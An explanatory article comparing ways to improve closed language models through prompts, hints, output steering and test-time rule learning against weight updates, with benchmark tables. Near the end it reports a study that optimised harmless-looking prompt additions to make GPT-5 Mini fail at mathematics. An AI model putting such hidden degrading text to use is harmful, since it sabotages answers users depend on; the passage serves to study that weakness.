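A user who can't train a closed model can still train a small open one to write prompts for it. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions about photographs in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026). They had noticed that models from different companies tend to fail in the same ways. When two models got the same question wrong, they made the same type of mistake 71–76% of the time. Given only the picture and question, a small classifier could also predict fairly well whether a model would fail.

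Their hint writer has 4 billion parameters. They trained it as follows:

1. They asked each closed model every training question three times and kept the questions it always got right or always got wrong.
2. GPT-5, which had the correct answer, wrote a hint for each question without giving the answer away. The closed model then tried again with the hint in its prompt, and the researchers kept only hints that led to a correct answer.
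3. They trained the hint writer to imitate these hints, using LoRA adapters.
4. They trained it further with reinforcement learning. A hint earned 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0 for leaving a right answer right, −0.5 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −1 for spoiling a right one.

In use, the small model takes the picture and question as input and writes one to three short hints for the closed model. A hint might be to check whether a player is holding a bat or a racket. The closed model then answers in a single call.

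| Model | No hint | One prompt optimised with GEPA | Hint written for another picture | Hint for this picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 75.4% | 74.9% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 84.2% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.4% | 85.7% | 84.0% | 88.1% |

The hints must contain something specific to the picture, because hints written for other pictures made the models slightly worse. The small model got only 77.6% right when asked directly, so it isn't simply passing on its own answers. Its hints also helped models it had not trained with. GPT-5.2 improved from 77.2% to 83.4% on a harder set of questions, but Claude 4.5 Opus, which already scored 91.0% on the original set, gained only 0.6 points there. The best models are now well ahead of all of these, so hints of this kind may have fewer errors left to correct.

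*RLPE* (2026) takes a related approach, using reinforcement learning to teach a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts.

Output steering is more direct but needs more access. The user trains a small open model and measures how the training changed its token probabilities. They then apply the same change to the closed model's probabilities:

steered log-probability = closed model's log-probability + (trained small model's − untrained small model's)

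The user rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the closed model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Training has moved the small model from 0.5 for each to 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no". The steered probabilities are then 0.27 and 0.73. The user picks the next token from these, adds it to the text, and queries the closed model again for the token after that. The method requires probabilities for every plausible token, and in the simplest version the two models must share a vocabulary. It can't be used with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return token probabilities.

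### Test-time learning through text

Most of these methods need correct answers or a scoring program. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, tries to learn from unlabelled questions as they arrive, as test-time training does, but stores what it learns as written rules. For each question, the frozen model does the following:

1. It answers the question with the most relevant rules from earlier questions in its prompt.
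2. It rewrites the question in different words and answers four of these versions.
3. The system treats the majority answer as correct. From the answers on each side it picks the one with the lowest perplexity, which is the one the model was most confident in.
4. The model compares the two and writes one rule about what to do and one about what to avoid.

In one example, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each. The right answer is 56/4 = 14 slices per person. The new rules are to include everyone the problem mentions, and not to divide by the number of friends alone.

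The researchers compared the method with others on Llama 3.1 8B. Every method had to answer each question as it arrived.

| Method | Changes weights | Average accuracy, four mathematics tests | Average ROUGE, four specialist fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No | 39.0% | 0.173 |
| Perplexity training (Hu and colleagues) | Yes | 40.3% | 0.181 |
| Training-Free GRPO, with majority votes | No | 41.1% | 0.162 |
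| Contrastive rules | No | 44.9% | 0.219 |

Three other gradient methods, from research on image classifiers, did worse than the frozen model on both averages. The contrastive method, used through an API, raised Qwen-Plus from 30% to 76.7% on the 2024 AIME and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66.7% to 83.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. On GSM8K, the method raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%, but it scored 87.4% with randomly chosen rules and 86.0% without the contrastive step. Much of the gain may therefore come from generating and comparing five answers. The choice of rules mattered more for questions about finance, where using random rules reduced the improvement by about a third.

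Generating the extra answers increased the response time from 2.1 seconds for a single call to 4.1 seconds when the calls ran in parallel and 10.3 seconds when they ran in sequence. The third step uses token probabilities, so a user who receives only text would need another way to choose between answers.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Could a prompt do everything a weight update does? One reason to think so is the link between linear attention and gradient steps that also underlies the simplest test-time training layers. Suppose a prompt contains examples, each with an input x_i and a number y_i. With the inputs as keys and the numbers as values, linear attention gives the same output for a new input x as a small linear predictor that started at zero and took one gradient step on the examples, with a suitable learning rate:

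Σ y_i (x_i · x), summed over the examples

With the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, both methods give 2 + 3 = 5 for the input (1, 1). The attention layer computes the trained predictor's answer in a forward pass, without changing its own weights.

This shows what attention can do under favourable conditions. Standard attention also applies softmax. In the worked example both matches equal 1, so each prompt example gets half the attention and the output is 2.5. The imitated step also trains only a small predictor, which exists in the model's activations while it reads the prompt. Test-time training can change the weights that determine how the model reads the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues found that gradient steps on the examples improved results on BIG-Bench Hard, which means in-context learning had not extracted everything from them.

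In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of learning. They invented languages made of digits, in which a grammar determines which strings are correct. For instance, one part of a string could be either "9 8 7" or "8 7". They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 correct strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and tested whether the models then assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to incorrect ones. The models can't have seen these languages before, so neither method benefits from memorised test data.

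Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, although a few models came close with prompts alone. The two methods did equally well on related languages. The fine-tuned and prompted versions of a model assigned similar probabilities to strings when they had only partly learned the language, but these probabilities diverged as both versions improved. Changing the language's symbols affected in-context learning but hardly affected fine-tuning. These differences suggest that the two methods do not carry out the same computation.

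In-context learning also improved with model size, but fine-tuning did not. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so prompts may come closer to fine-tuning in today's much larger models. A prompt seems most likely to replace a weight update when pretraining has prepared the model for that kind of task.

### Prompts and weight updates compared

A fair comparison of training and prompting gives both the same model, data and compute. Compute is the hardest to match because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, training uses a lot of it at the start, while long prompts use a lot every time someone runs them. Most of the experiments that come close to a fair comparison train on a prepared set of tasks, not on a single request.

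Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, using the same training tasks. GRPO updated a LoRA adapter and had 24,000 attempts for each test.

| Test | Original prompt and weights | Updated weights (GRPO) | Updated prompts (GEPA) | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
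| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |

Updating the prompts worked clearly better than updating the weights on the first three tests. These tests use systems that call the model several times, and instructions can specify what each call is for. The final score used in reinforcement learning carries much less information. Still, 24,000 attempts raised the HotpotQA score by only one point, which suggests that the reinforcement learning may have worked less well than it could have. Updating all the weights instead of an adapter gave similar results. On AIME, where the model needs skill more than an explanation of the task, updating the weights helped twice as much as updating the prompts.

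In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving the prompts with GEPA and training the weights for six reinforcement learning steps. They then tested the new weights and the new prompts separately and together. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the new prompts alone 10.6%, and both together 21.2%. On mathematics, nearly all of the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. Neither result is a fair comparison of prompts and weights, because the prompts had developed alongside the trained weights and may not have been the best ones for the original model, and the mathematics model was unusually poor at following instructions.

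In another test, the model had to find a path through a network, and at first nearly every attempt scored zero. Reinforcement learning alone therefore made no progress for about 250 steps. When prompt updates were added, progress began at around step 50, because the written feedback showed where each path went wrong. TTT-Discover can't learn from a group of attempts that all score zero, so written feedback might help it too.

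Other comparisons are less fair than they look. The Youtu-Agent Team points out that its $18 method beat models whose reinforcement learning had cost over $10,000, but the method used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, while the trained models had only 32 billion. DeepSeek's model scored higher than any of them even before the lessons were added to its prompt. When the team applied its method to Qwen3-32B, the 2024 AIME score rose from 29.1% to 33.5%. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to as much as 67.0%. These two models also differ, but the results suggest that weight updates gained far more at this size, at a much higher price.

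The contrastive rules did better than the perplexity training of Hu and colleagues on the same model and questions, but the paper doesn't show that both methods used the same amount of compute. On single discovery problems, TTT-Discover usually did better than search with a frozen model given the same number of attempts, though often only slightly.

Nobody outside the companies can compare test-time training with prompting on the strongest closed models, because that requires taking gradient steps on them. It is therefore unknown how much test-time training would add to GPT-6 Astra with a good prompt.

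### Length, cost and replacement

A prompt has to fit in the model's context, and the model has to process it for every request. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) produces contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. At GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million tokens, sending 18,282 tokens of notes with each of 1,000 requests would cost $183. An adapter adds no tokens to the prompt.

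Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, because they can reuse its key-value cache. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%. The same saving would reduce the cost of the notes from $183 to about $32. Shorter instructions cost even less, and GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than those of an earlier method based on worked examples. But GEPA scored 46.4% on AppWorld, 13 points below the detailed notes, so a shorter prompt can leave out things the model needs.

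People can read a prompt but not an adapter. They can delete a line that is wrong or contains private information, whereas removing one fact from trained weights is difficult. But reading a prompt doesn't always reveal what it will do. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. A few remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins reduced its AIME score from 76% to 10%. The model had started ending most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

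Prompts can also be reused when a provider replaces a model, while an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A prompt can lose some of its benefit when moved to another model, especially from a strong model to a weak one. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that written rules can become a poor match for a model that later changes. If a provider retires a model, users can at least test the old prompt on the replacement and run the optimisation again if the score has dropped.
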